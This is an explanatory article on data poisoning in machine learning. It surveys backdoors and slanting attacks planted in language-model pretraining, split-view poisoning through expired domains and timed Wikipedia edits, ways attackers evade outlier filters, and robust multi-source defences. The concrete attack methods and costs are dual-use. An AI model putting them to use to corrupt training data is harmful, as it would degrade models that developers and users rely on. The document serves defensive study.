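# Checking and cleaning training data from many untrusted sources against poisoning

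## How poisoned data differs from poor data

Machine learning builds software from examples, called training data, instead of hand-written rules. A training algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Developers train spam filters on emails that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and train large language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on trillions of words of text. They write very little of this data themselves. They scrape it from websites, license it from vendors, collect it from hospitals or customers, or generate it with other models.

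A record is one item of training data, such as a document, a labelled image or a question with its answer. Its source is whoever or whatever supplied it. Data is heterogeneous when its sources' honest contributions differ in content, format and reliability. Data is untrusted when someone outside the developer's control could have written or altered it. Data poisoning means adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves.

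NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters soon followed. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives two cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations with its users, picked up offensive statements from them. A group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens under an antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search.

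### From records to behaviour

For each record the training algorithm computes a loss, a number that is large when the model's output disagrees with the record. It then searches for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

average loss = (loss on record 1 + loss on record 2 + … + loss on record n) / n

Every record contributes one term to the training loss, regardless of who supplied it. One false record among thousands therefore changes the parameters very little, but a few dozen that all push in the same direction can change them considerably, especially where there are few legitimate records on the same subject.

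Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of mostly web text. This gives it general knowledge, but it is still awkward to use. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers. In preference training, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

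Pretraining data is the easiest training data for outsiders to tamper with. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or fill a website with text, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the edits to appear in the periodic copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data of OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

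Fewer people can write to fine-tuning data, mainly contractors, volunteers and those who upload to public repositories. Companies often check these sets by hand, but an attacker who gets in has more effect per record. Preference data comes from paid raters and from users, and user feedback is a long-known route for poisoning. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who holds an ordinary account on a shared spam filter and mislabels mail.

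### What attackers want

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the whole model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that developers can usually detect it because accuracy on ordinary tests falls. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) observes that developers have already paid for the training run by then.

A targeted attack makes a model give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs without changing its general accuracy. Cinà and colleagues imagine a company that floods people with spam containing a competitor's name, until their spam filters associate the name with spam and block the competitor's real promotions. Testing the filter on a broad sample of mail would show almost no sign of the attack.

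Backdoors are even harder to find by testing because the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or visual pattern. In a 2017 demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier identified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs.

An attacker may also want to slant the model's answers on matters of opinion or fact, sometimes for an ordinary commercial reason such as selling printers. This kind of attack uses no trigger, so the slant reaches every user who asks about the subject.

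Zhang and colleagues tested several of these aims on language models that they trained from scratch, with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and then put the models through normal fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect at the end:

- a backdoor that made the model answer in gibberish
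- a backdoor that made it repeat the private text in its prompt
- a slant in comparisons of products and facts, after which the largest model stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California

The fourth, a backdoor meant to stop the model refusing harmful requests, did not survive safety training. Earlier "sleeper agent" experiments had found that safety training failed to remove such behaviour, but in those experiments the researchers had planted it after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on the same measure. Later experiments planted a simple backdoor with about 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, so their percentages are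 only a guide to commercial models.

### Records with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, every record looks correct, unlike a picture of a cat labelled as a dog. The attacker controls only a record's content, not its label. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic setting, since attackers can submit program files to a shared database but antivirus tools assign the labels.

Cinà and colleagues describe a method that starts from a photograph of a parrot. The attacker changes its pixels slightly, so that the network's internal representation of the picture lands close to that of a particular photograph of a dog. To a person, the picture still shows a parrot, and its label, "parrot", is accurate. A model fine-tuned on the picture then classifies the dog photograph as a parrot. The method fails if training also changes the part of the network that produces the representation.

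Poisoned records with correct labels can do more damage than mislabeled ones. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added 3% poisoned records to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used it to train ResNet-18, a common image classifier that reached 94.95% accuracy when trained on clean data. Switching the records' labels by a simple rule lowered accuracy by 0.16 percentage points. Crafted pictures with their original labels lowered it by 5.54 points, but they took 162 hours to make on eight graphics processors, whereas switching labels took no time.

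### Random errors and chosen records

Real datasets contain many unintended errors. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) cites wrong labels in 8% to 38% of records across several datasets. Models often perform well despite such errors, and can even be more accurate than the labels they were trained on. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz) notes that labels from user feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make, including filters trained on those same labels.

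Independent labeling errors cancel out. If spam is labeled +1 and legitimate mail −1, and each label flips with probability η regardless of the email's content, then the average label for any kind of email shrinks to (1 − 2η) times its true value. At η = 3%, the factor is 0.94, so evidence that a word indicates spam becomes 6% weaker but still points the same way. With enough records, the remaining noise averages out.

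An invented example shows what changes when someone chooses the records. A training set contains 4,000 emails, 20 of which are legitimate messages from one supplier.

With 3% random label errors, 120 emails are mislabelled. They are scattered over the whole set, and on average fewer than one is among the supplier's 20. Each also tends to look odd next to similar emails. For example, a meeting invitation labelled "spam" sits among hundreds of similar messages labelled "legitimate", so a filter that compares neighbouring records has a fair chance of finding it.

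Suppose instead that the 120 emails come from an attacker. All are real spam, correctly labelled, and mention the supplier's name. Of the 140 emails that contain the name, 120 are now spam, or six in seven. The model learns that the name indicates spam, which is true in this data. The emails' effects don't cancel out, since the emails are consistent with each other, and checking labels against content finds no errors.

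Experiments show the same for attacks on overall accuracy. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary) kept an error rate near 1% on handwritten digits with up to 30% of labels flipped at random, but carefully selected flips seriously damaged it. Xiao and colleagues define the selection as a search for the set of label flips that raises the classifier's error most, with a fixed limit on the number of flips. Finding the best set generally takes too much computation, so they search for good approximations.

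*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate. In one experiment, simulated attackers added about 124 records of their choosing to 4,137 training emails from the Enron spam collection, an addition of 3%. The simulated defender then removed the most unusual 5% of each class before training, using each of five outlier detectors in turn. Test error still rose from 3% to 24%, partly because the attackers had placed their records close together, so that none of them looked isolated.

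Koh and colleagues obtained these numbers by assuming an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. Their poisoned emails were lists of word counts, and a human reader might have found them strange. The same attack had little effect on a set of handwritten ones and sevens, whose two classes are easy to separate. Random errors can also do harm. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that label flips visibly hurt two linear models, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy with 20% of labels flipped. Honest mistakes can also follow a pattern, for example when a whole team of annotators misreads the same instruction. The amount of damage is therefore an unreliable way to tell poisoned data from poor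 data. They differ in how the records came about, because poisoned records are chosen by someone who may know the filter, while ordinary errors arise without regard to it.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can fail by removing a clean record, which is a false positive, or by keeping a poisoned one, which is a false negative. Suppose that a dataset holds 10,000 records, 100 of them poisoned, and that a filter produces this result:

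| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Clean records (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean records that the filter removes, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The retention rate is the share of poisoned records that remain after filtering, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Only 90 of the 585 records the filter removed were poisoned.

Neither rate measures the effect on the model. Researchers measure that with the attack success rate, which is how often the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted on a stated test. If a model gives the planted answer to 160 of 200 questions that contain the trigger, the rate is 80%. Researchers need to compare this figure with a clean model's, because a clean model might give the same answer to a few of the questions by chance. Attack success can also stay high when few poisoned records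 are retained. If ten records are enough to plant the backdoor, a filter that removes 90 of 100 poisoned records may leave the attack success rate at 80%.

Each of these rates applies to a particular attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it will meet. The filter above might remove 90 of 100 records from an attacker who had never heard of it, but only 5 of 100 from one who had studied its threshold, which would raise retention from 10% to 95%. Koh and colleagues designed three attacks to evade outlier detectors, and all three got past them, while none of the older attacks they tried did.

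### Three difficulties

Three things make it hard to declare a mixed body of data fit for training, and one is the sources. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, count diverse, uncurated sources among the main risks to language models, and add that poor records of provenance (where a record came from and what has happened to it since) increase the risk. A developer with thousands of sources that normally produce different kinds of data can vouch for few of them, and an unusual record may be an attack or the normal output of an unusual source.

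Quality scores can also miss poisoned data. A quality score estimates how useful a record should be in training, typically from a few properties such as fluency or agreement with a label. The spam that names the supplier would pass on both. Even for accidental errors, Whang and colleagues report that repairing well-defined faults does not reliably improve the model and sometimes makes it worse.

Finally, crafted records survive cleaning meant to remove them. Whang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no sanitization technique could adequately defend against carefully designed attacks. They based this on experiments by Koh and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Those experiments covered only five detectors and simple linear classifiers.

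## Tracing the sources and deciding which to believe

When a record's content gives no sign of an attack, a developer can still ask where the record came from. That work starts with an inventory of sources, which some laws now require in part. For each source, the inventory lists who can write to it, when someone captured its content, and whether the content can change afterwards. Typical entries look like this:

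| Source | Who can write to it | When someone captures it | Can it change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of links to images | Whoever owns each web domain today | When each developer downloads the images | Yes, until the download |
| Periodic copy of Wikipedia | Anyone, until an editor undoes the change | On announced dates, article by article | No, so a bad edit stays in the copy |
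| Archive of crawled web pages | Whoever controls each site | During each crawl | No, but the next crawl may differ |
| Answers written by a contractor | The contractor's staff | On delivery | Only if someone edits the file |
| Feedback from users | Anyone with an account | Continuously | Yes, as new feedback arrives |

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined these questions for some of the most widely used datasets. Compilers of image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, because the pictures take up hundreds of terabytes and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer then downloads the pictures from the original websites. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead publish copies of the content.

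The developer trusts several groups of strangers: the people who compiled the dataset, the programmers of the download tool, and the owners of all the websites in the dataset. A single tool, img2dataset, made about three quarters of the download requests that Carlini and colleagues recorded.

### Buying the domains behind a dataset

If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can register the name and decide what appears at every address under it. The published list still holds the old address and caption, but the picture may be different. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later downloader see different content at the same address.

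They looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, then checked what the expired ones would cost. The shares for six of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
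| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domains. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released during the study, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it on the first day. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

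Carlini and colleagues tested whether such small shares matter by replacing 1,000 pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced only pictures on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, and left the captions unchanged. A model they then trained to match pictures with text gave the planted label to six of the ten targeted pictures. In a parallel test, a safety filter built on the model marked nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

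People were still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a reseller who was showing advertisements.

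### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

The estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in an archived copy depends on the attacker predicting when each article will be copied. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably miss the next copy. But Wikipedia archives the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Its programs copy the articles in numerical order at a steady pace over most of a day, and Wikipedia publishes live statistics on their progress. From earlier copies, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the programs would reach a given article. They also found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An edit made shortly before an article is copied therefore has a fair chance of being included, and it stays in the copy even if an editor removes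 it from the live page minutes later.

They calculated the 6.5% from the public edit history and made no edits themselves. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would prevent anyone from poisoning that share of the whole site, so the figure better describes the odds of poisoning a few chosen articles. Smaller editions were often more exposed. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. A small edition takes less time to copy, so the timing of the copy is easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also rely on Wikipedia more heavily than developers of English ones.

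Wikipedia could remove much of the attacker's advantage by changing when it copies or releases its articles. If it copied them in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, an attacker's edit would miss the copy about 90% of the time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate this would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop someone who picks articles that few people watch, or who writes a false statement that editors accept as true.

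### What a hash proves

An old remedy for split-view poisoning is to check each file's cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file's entire content. Changing a single pixel changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the dataset's compiler publishes a hash next to each address, a developer can hash the downloaded picture and discard it if the hashes differ.

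Carlini and colleagues proposed this to the compilers of all ten datasets. By 2024, when the paper appeared at a security conference, six datasets included hashes of the pictures and img2dataset had an option to check them. Three new datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. A reviewer objected that the attack works only where nobody uses standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that no large dataset of the previous decade had used them.

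Developers have a practical reason to skip the check. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Website owners often resize, crop and recompress pictures, so a strict check would discard 62% of those still online. LAION-400M's compilers made the hashes optional for this reason. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more pictures, but attackers can craft a different picture that passes it.

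A matching hash proves that the file is the one the compiler saw, but not that the person who made it was honest. If an attacker wrote a web page before the compiler's first visit, the hash will match the poisoned page, and a later corrected version will fail the check. The compiler can therefore use hashes to answer the inventory's question about later changes, but not the question of who wrote the content. Carlini and colleagues found no general answer to that second question for archives such as Common Crawl, where no trusted original exists, nobody reviews the pages, and honest owners may rewrite them completely between crawls.

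### Public campaigns

Some people now openly try to poison training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project started in January 2026 whose stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Website owners can hide the project's links in their pages, where people will not notice them but programs collecting training data will follow them. The links lead to code with logic errors and other bugs. One unnamed source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore did not know how many sites had joined or whether developers could easily filter the material out, and reported no effect on any trained model.

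A Reddit group called r/poison gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a while. Reddit took no action against the group, because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

That episode shows an effect on a search product, not that training changed any model. A search summary draws on pages that a search engine finds when the user asks, so it can repeat a false post without any change to the model's parameters. The same caution applies to a case quoted on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a false web page about reporters who excel at eating hot dogs, and chatbots including Google's Gemini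 repeated it in less than 24 hours. Developers don't normally retrain and release a large model within a day, so live search is the likelier explanation. A planted comment must get into a corpus to affect training, and only some do.

These campaigns are still useful to someone compiling an inventory, because they show that some people who can write to a source want to corrupt it. Hostile authors are also hard to distinguish from commercial ones. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that poisoning groups do much the same thing as brands that write web pages to influence AI answers.

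### Why merging sources helps an attacker

Most developers pour all their sources into one pile and then clean the pile. An old result in learning theory shows what an attacker gains from this. In 1993, Kearns and Li considered an attacker who can rewrite each record in a dataset with probability α. They proved that no training method can guarantee an error rate below

α / (1 − α)

however large the dataset is. With α at 1%, the limit is about 1%. At 10% it is 11%, and at 20% it is 25%.

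A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that an attacker wrote 100 of 1,000 records, so that α is 10%, and that one unusual kind of email makes up one ninth of honest mail. The 900 honest records then contain about 100 of these emails, all correctly labelled "legitimate". The attacker's 100 records are emails of the same kind, all labelled "spam". The training data now has about 100 of these emails under each label, and nothing in it shows which labels are honest. If the training method settles on the wrong label, the resulting filter misclassifies one ninth of honest mail, or 11%. Ten times as much data wouldn't help if the attacker still wrote 10% of it, because each label would then have about 1,000 of these emails. The limit is a worst case, since it depends on the task having a category of just the right size, but an attacker can look for one.

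Now suppose the same 1,000 records came from ten companies with 100 records each, and one company is the attacker. Each of the nine honest companies has about 11 of the unusual emails, labelled "legitimate", while the attacker has 100 of them, labelled "spam". The vote is a tie if each record gets one vote, but "legitimate" wins nine to one if each company gets one vote.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt and each record is labelled with its source, a model's error still approaches the lowest possible as the honest sources grow. This holds even if the attacker sees all the data, knows the training method and completely rewrites the corrupt sources. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that, with enough data, a method very probably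 gets close to the best possible model.)

The method compares the sources in pairs. For each pair, it considers every model that training could produce, computes each model's average loss on both sources, and takes the largest difference between the two losses as the distance between the sources. It keeps any source that is close to at least half of the others. Honest sources pass because large samples of the same kind of data resemble each other. A corrupt source passes only if it is close to at least one honest source, in which case training on it does little harm. The theorem does not account for the computation required, and nobody can search through every model that a large neural network could become.

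Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that merging the sources removes the advantage. If a method combines all the sources before training, even robustly, there are tasks on which its error exceeds α / (8(1 − α)) with a probability above 5%, where α is now the share of corrupt sources. With a fifth of the sources corrupt, this bound is about 3%, and more data doesn't reduce it. The attacker is no stronger than before, but the developer has discarded the information about which records came from the same source.

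With source labels intact, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√(km) + α/√m

where k is the number of honest sources and m is the number of records in each. Take ten sources with 10,000 records each, two of them corrupt. The sum is about 0.0055, compared with 0.01 for an honest participant who trains on its own 10,000 records. In this setting, sharing data pays even when a fifth of the partners are malicious.

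All of this assumes that every honest source draws its records from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of content with the same kinds of label. The ten companies would have to receive the same kinds of email in the same proportions. The assumption fails for the heterogeneous data that most developers have.

### When honest sources differ

Suppose that ten clinics each report their average recovery time after an operation. Nine reports are honest, and the average over those nine is 10 days. The tenth clinic falsely reports 14 days. Here are two versions of the case:

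| | Honest reports (days) | False report | Mean of all ten | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar patients | 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10, 10, 10, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2 | 14 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Different patients | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 14 | 10.4 | 10.5 |

When the patients are similar, the false report is 4 days from the median, while every honest report is within 0.2 days of it. A filter that drops reports more than 3 days from the median removes only the false one.

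When the clinics treat different patients, one honest clinic also reports 14, the same as the false figure. The same filter removes both reports of 14, along with the honest reports of 6 and 7. That deletes three of the nine honest reports, and the mean of the remaining six is 10.5, further from the truth than the unfiltered mean. A wider threshold would keep every report, including the attacker's. The ten numbers alone don't show which 14 is false, or even that the false report is a 14 rather than the 6.

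*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) measured how much harm such differences do in distributed training, where each participant keeps its own data. At each step, every participant computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss on its own data fastest, and sends it to a central server. The server combines the gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A corrupt participant may send the server any values in place of its true gradient.

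Write gᵢ for the gradient of honest source i, g for the average over all honest sources, and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector. Allouah and colleagues describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B, chosen so that for every setting of the parameters

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

The left side measures how much the honest sources disagree about how to change the model. At the best joint model, g is zero, so G limits how much they can disagree there. B limits how much more they can disagree when the model is far from its best.

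In the clinic example, the model is a single number, the estimated recovery time. If the loss is half the squared error, each clinic's gradient is the estimate minus its own report. The disagreement is therefore the same for every estimate, so B is 0 and G² is the variance of the honest reports. The variance is 0.013 for the similar clinics and 6.7 for the different ones, about 500 times as much.

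B matters when some sources' gradients change more than others' as the parameters change. Allouah and colleagues give an example with a single parameter θ, in which one source's gradient is θ and the other's is always zero. Their average is θ/2, and each gradient is θ/2 away from it. This disagreement grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G alone can bound it, but B = 1 with G = 0 matches it exactly.

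If f of n sources are corrupt, Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

Even below that limit, with G above zero, the worst-case excess loss is at least

(G² / 8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. For 100 sources, the two formulas give:

| B | Corrupt share must be below | Minimum excess loss with 10 corrupt sources | With 16 corrupt sources |
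|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

(The last two columns are multiples of G²/8μ.)

When B is 0, the familiar honest-majority rule holds. When B is 2, an attacker who controls 17 of 100 sources can do unlimited damage, and one who controls 16 is already close to that threshold. The proof uses the same ambiguity as the clinic example. Allouah and colleagues construct data that could have come from either of two groups of honest sources, each with a different best model, so any single model is wrong for at least one group.

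They also ran an experiment on handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each holding examples of only one digit. The corrupt participants sent reversed gradients. Four well-known robust methods for combining gradients all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were corrupt, although older theory allowed for up to half.

Robust methods can lower accuracy even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained on handwritten digits spread over 20 honest participants, with some digits much rarer than others. When the participants held similar data, plain averaging and the robust rules all reached about 98% accuracy. When they held different digits, averaging still reached 98.75%, but taking the median of each parameter's gradient reached only 80%, and two other common robust rules reached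 83% and 90%. The robust rules treated the participants with rare digits as outliers, so the models learned only the most common digits.

An attacker can exploit this without sending anything false. In another test, 5 of 25 participants copied one honest participant. Accuracy was 93% with plain averaging, but fell to 64% with the median rule and 37% with Krum, which picks the gradient closest to its neighbours. No filter can distinguish the copies from the honest participant's gradient by content, because they are identical.

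Karimireddy and colleagues recommend averaging the gradients in small random groups before applying a robust rule. The group averages resemble each other more than the individual gradients do, but one corrupt member can corrupt its whole group's average, so the corrupt share can triple with groups of three. Another rule, which shortens any gradient that is too far from a running estimate, kept 92% accuracy under the copying attack. Heterogeneity therefore harms some defences more than others, although the limits proved by Allouah and colleagues apply to all of them.

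### Comparing sources with a trusted set

A developer who has some data known to be clean can do better than count votes. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) uses a small reference set of records believed clean to give each source a weight between 0 and 1. The method balances favoring sources whose data resembles the reference set against spreading the weight widely, so that the model learns from as many records as possible. The developer sets this balance with a single parameter, λ, chosen by testing on the reference set.

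At one extreme of λ, the method treats all sources as equally good, which amounts to merging them. At the other extreme, it puts all the weight on the source closest to the reference set. If the reference set is one of the sources, this means training on the clean data alone. Between the extremes, a doubtful source still contributes something. If the data came from ten clinics, a developer who had checked one clinic's records in person could give less weight to a clinic whose data disagreed with those records, without having to decide whether that clinic was lying.

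The later theorem by Konstantinov and colleagues needs no trusted data and covers a stronger attacker, who can alter individual records after seeing them. But it assumes that most sources are honest and that the honest ones are alike. An honest majority matters less with a reference set, as long as the set represents what the model should learn. If the reference set contains only adult patients, an honest children's clinic will look as suspicious as a dishonest one.

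### From ten sources to millions of websites

Researchers developed most of this theory for distributed training with a few dozen participants, who can send the server anything they like. Someone who poisons a website can supply only text or pictures, but the theory's limits on what a defence can achieve remain relevant. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that, in the setting they studied, the smallest error a method can guarantee is the same, up to a constant factor, whether corrupt participants send arbitrary gradients or follow the rules with poisoned data.

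Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared two ways of spreading the same amount of poison. The damage grows with the differences between sources when the poison fills a few sources completely, and with the differences between records within a source when it is spread thinly through all of them. Suppose 10% of all records are poisoned and the variance of the gradients between sources is four times the variance within them. Concentrated poison then sets an error floor about four times as high as scattered poison does. Buying an expired domain gives an attacker a whole source, while editing Wikipedia gives control of a few records in a mostly clean one. When sources differ more than the records within them, such domains therefore need closer checking than Wikipedia.

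The guarantees carry over less well than the limits, partly because websites are small. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that adding sources cannot make up for having few records in each. If a share α of the sources is corrupt and each source has m records, there are tasks on which the error exceeds α/(8m) with a probability above 5%, however many sources there are. With 10% of sites corrupt and five pages per site, that lower bound is 0.25%. The lowest error their method can guarantee is much higher, around 4.5% before constant factors.

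An attacker can also create new sources. Hoang (2024) points out in *The poison of dimensionality* that if each source gets one vote, an attacker's influence depends on the share of sources it controls, not on how much they publish. But the theory takes the number of corrupt sources as given, and on the web anyone can register another domain for a few dollars. A developer who gives each domain one vote therefore has to be strict about admitting new domains, for example by requiring a long history under the same owner.

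Larger models are harder to protect. Hoang proved that for simple linear models, robust averaging over individual records cannot prevent an attacker from producing a chosen outcome once the model has at least 169 × (H/P)² parameters, where H and P are the numbers of honest and poisoned records. With 100 honest records for each poisoned one, that is about 1.7 million parameters, and language models have billions. Hoang expects that grouping records by source would raise the threshold in proportion to the number of records per source, but has not proved it. The proof also assumes that honest inputs point equally in all directions, which isn't true of text, and it doesn't cover neural networks.

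These theorems also concern a model's average performance. Honest data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so a model with a backdoor could still satisfy the guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues. Karimireddy and colleagues say they address only overall accuracy, and call defence against backdoors on heterogeneous data an open problem. Source-level voting can catch someone trying to change what a model says about a common subject, but it offers much less protection against 250 documents on a subject that no honest source mentions.

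One practical response for a web corpus is to keep the source of every record and compare each site with similar ones, such as medical sites with other medical sites and recipe blogs with other recipe blogs. Carlini and colleagues suggest a related check for image datasets, accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Honest sources differ less within a small group of similar sites, which lowers G and B, but an attacker can take over a small group more easily. To break every possible defence, an attacker needs 167 sites in a mixed pool of 1,000 with B = 2, but only 10 in a group of 20 nearly identical sites with B = 0.

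## Measuring data quality on more than one dimension

After comparing the sources, a developer has to choose which of their records to train on. Most developers do this by giving each record one or more quality scores. The practice comes from database management, where data quality means how well data suits its user's purpose. In *Data Quality Awareness*, Dong, Sahri and Palpanas distinguish dimensions from metrics. A dimension is one aspect of quality, such as completeness, and a metric is a procedure that gives a dataset a value on that dimension, which may be a number, a category or a yes or no.

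### Five dimensions for a table

Take an invented hospital table with 1,000 patients and ten columns, or 10,000 cells.

| Dimension | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Staff compare 200 birth dates with identity papers, and 196 match | 98% |
| Completeness | 9,700 of the 10,000 cells contain a value | 97% |
| Consistency | 985 of the 1,000 rows obey the rule that no patient leaves before arriving | 98.5% |
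| Timeliness | 850 patients confirmed their address within the past year | 85% |
| Representativeness | 20% of the patients are over 65, against 30% of the people the hospital serves | 10 points too low |

The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of dimension. If the 300 empty cells fall in 300 different rows, only 70% of rows are complete, although 97% of cells are filled. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses postal codes to illustrate a similar problem with accuracy. A metric based on numerical distance would give an error of only 1% if 79200 were recorded instead of 80000, but a letter with the wrong code will not arrive.

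Zhou and colleagues also found that the dimensions overlap and that the field has no standard metrics for them, so two teams can report different accuracy figures for the same table. The figures are still usable within one team, because the table's columns define what a complete row contains, its rules define what counts as a contradiction, and the team can check its values against outside records such as identity papers or a census.

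### What web text lacks

Counting empty cells is a way to measure how complete a table is. A web page has no columns, so its completeness can only mean something vaguer, such as whether the page covers what a reader would expect.

Accuracy is the dimension most affected when data comes from the web, because there is no file of right answers to check against, and the obvious substitute, Wikipedia, is itself one of the sources that need checking. Inconsistency is also weaker evidence of bad data. If a patient in the hospital table leaves before arriving, at least one of the two dates must be wrong, but two doctors who recommend different treatments on their websites may both be honest. Dong and colleagues note that combining varied sources often creates such conflicts, which lowers measured accuracy and consistency.

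Timeliness can be only partly measured, because an archive records when a program copied a page, which may be years after someone wrote it. Age also matters more for a page about tax rates than for one about Roman roads. Measuring representativeness requires a population to compare the data with, and developers disagree about what mixture of text a model should learn from.

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) reports that data quality for language models has no agreed definition. Some researchers count a dataset's diversity as part of its quality, while others treat it separately. Most studies use "quality" to mean correctness or cleanness.

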